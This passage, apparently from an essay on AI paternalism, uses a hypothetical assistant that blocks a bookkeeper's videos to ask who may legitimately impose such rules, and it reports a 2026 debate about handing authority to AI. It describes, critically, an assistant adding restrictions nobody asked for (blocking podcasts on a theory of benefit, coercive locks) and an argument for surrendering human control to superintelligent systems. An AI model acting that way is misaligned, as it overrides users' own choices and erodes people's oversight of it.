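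It could ask its users to vote. Steingrüber and Baum warn that if an AI system's rules are set democratically, some people may reasonably reject the voting procedure itself, and people who disagree deeply may agree on too little to be useful. Even if 70 percent of users voted for the video block, the rest would lose their videos for their own good. Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgment with input from the people affected, and adding safeguards against AI monopolies. The safeguards would probably help the bookkeeper most, because a rule matters less to her if she can easily go elsewhere.

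When Wall calls the differential "vanishingly small", he also assumes an impersonal enforcer, unlike a spouse or an employer. An assistant that wakes the bookkeeper, reads her mail and chats with her at night is involved in far more of her life than a tax office. Some participants in *A Life of Its Own* even regarded their AI companions as partners. Wall doesn't discuss such cases, but by his criterion an unjustified lock could damage the bookkeeper's autonomy well beyond the loss of the videos, because she might use the rest of her phone worrying that the assistant could take that away too.

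If a company with 40 million users is wrong about what would be good for one in twenty of them, a single update could harm two million people overnight. Laws affect millions of people too, but legislators usually have to debate them in public first. If there were many assistants with different rules, people could compare the results and abandon the bad ones. They would have little to compare a single dominant assistant with, so Clarke's reverse wager would be a stronger reason to keep ideals of the good out of its rules.

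The company's judgment may also be self-serving. If the company sells the Italian course, it profits whenever it decides that someone should study Italian. Sunstein (2026) argues in *Liberal AI* that even choice engines that leave people free to choose need legal safeguards, because self-interested actors could use them to exploit people's biases.

### Good judgment and authority

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should hand decisions to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems. As she described the reasoning, once AI is demonstrably better than any person at tasks such as keeping people from harming themselves, refusing to hand over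 control becomes irrational or even unethical. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI both publicly favored keeping people in charge.

As Mills described it, the reasoning commits what Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy. Suppose the assistant's predictions about the bookkeeper were always right, and she would be better off learning Italian. That would be an excellent reason for her to take its advice, but it wouldn't explain why the company would be permitted to lock her phone if she didn't.

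Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will to AI. Axios stood by Mills's article, which it had published. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), Amodei said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He also distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a particular task, such as driving a car.

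If the bookkeeper asked the assistant to keep her off the videos, the phone block is a task it is completing for her. But if the company imposed the block because it disapproves of how she spends her evenings, the block governs her in a small way, and Amodei's appeal to legitimacy would count against it.

### Who chose the rule and who can leave

The same two-hour block can therefore be easy or nearly impossible to defend. The assessments below apply the seven conditions to different versions of the case.

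| Who chose the block | Who is subject to it | How she can end it | Could the defenses justify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | An adult | By giving a day's notice | Yes, without any appeal to perfectionism |
| The user | An adult | Not at all for a year | Doubtful, since she may change her mind |
| The company | An adult | With one tap | Probably, as a nudge, if she knows about it |
| The company | An adult | Only by losing access to her money and accounts | No |
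| A legislature | An adult | Not at all | Only with strong evidence that gentler measures fail |
| Her parents | A 12-year-old | By persuading her parents | Usually |

The bookkeeper may set the rule herself on Sunday and still want to break it on Wednesday night. Wall thinks binding commitments are an important way for people to lead their lives on their own terms, so the assistant needn't give in as soon as she complains. But he also thinks concern for autonomy limits how far people can bind themselves. Requiring a day's notice to drop the rule seems a sensible compromise, because a craving will often pass by then, while someone who has really changed her mind can get out by Thursday. One of Overlord's founders has instead told the software to charge him $50 if he disables its control over his screen time.

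The bookkeeper's consent covers only what she agreed to. Another of Overlord's sample rules is to block any "rabbit holes" during working hours, which leaves the software to determine what counts as one. If she bans short videos and the assistant also starts blocking podcasts on the theory that she would benefit, the company can no longer say it is enforcing her rule.

When the company chooses the rule, whether it coerces her depends largely on whether she can opt out. A block that she can turn off with one tap is much like the healthy food at eye level in the cafeteria, if she knows about the switch and loses nothing by using it. If turning it off means losing access to her bank account, the company has coerced her and fails the condition about authority, even if Italian would be good for her.

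A legislature would have more authority than the company, but it would still have to meet the other conditions. It would struggle to show that a compulsory block was better than a delay or a block that adults could turn off. It might reasonably require companies to offer either of these alternatives.

If the user is 12, her parents can choose the block for her, as even Mill would allow. Governments can also set age limits, as China did for games and Australia for social media accounts. A company that enforces the parents' rule acts on their authority, so it should lift the block if they ask, and once she turns 18 it should keep the block only if she asks.
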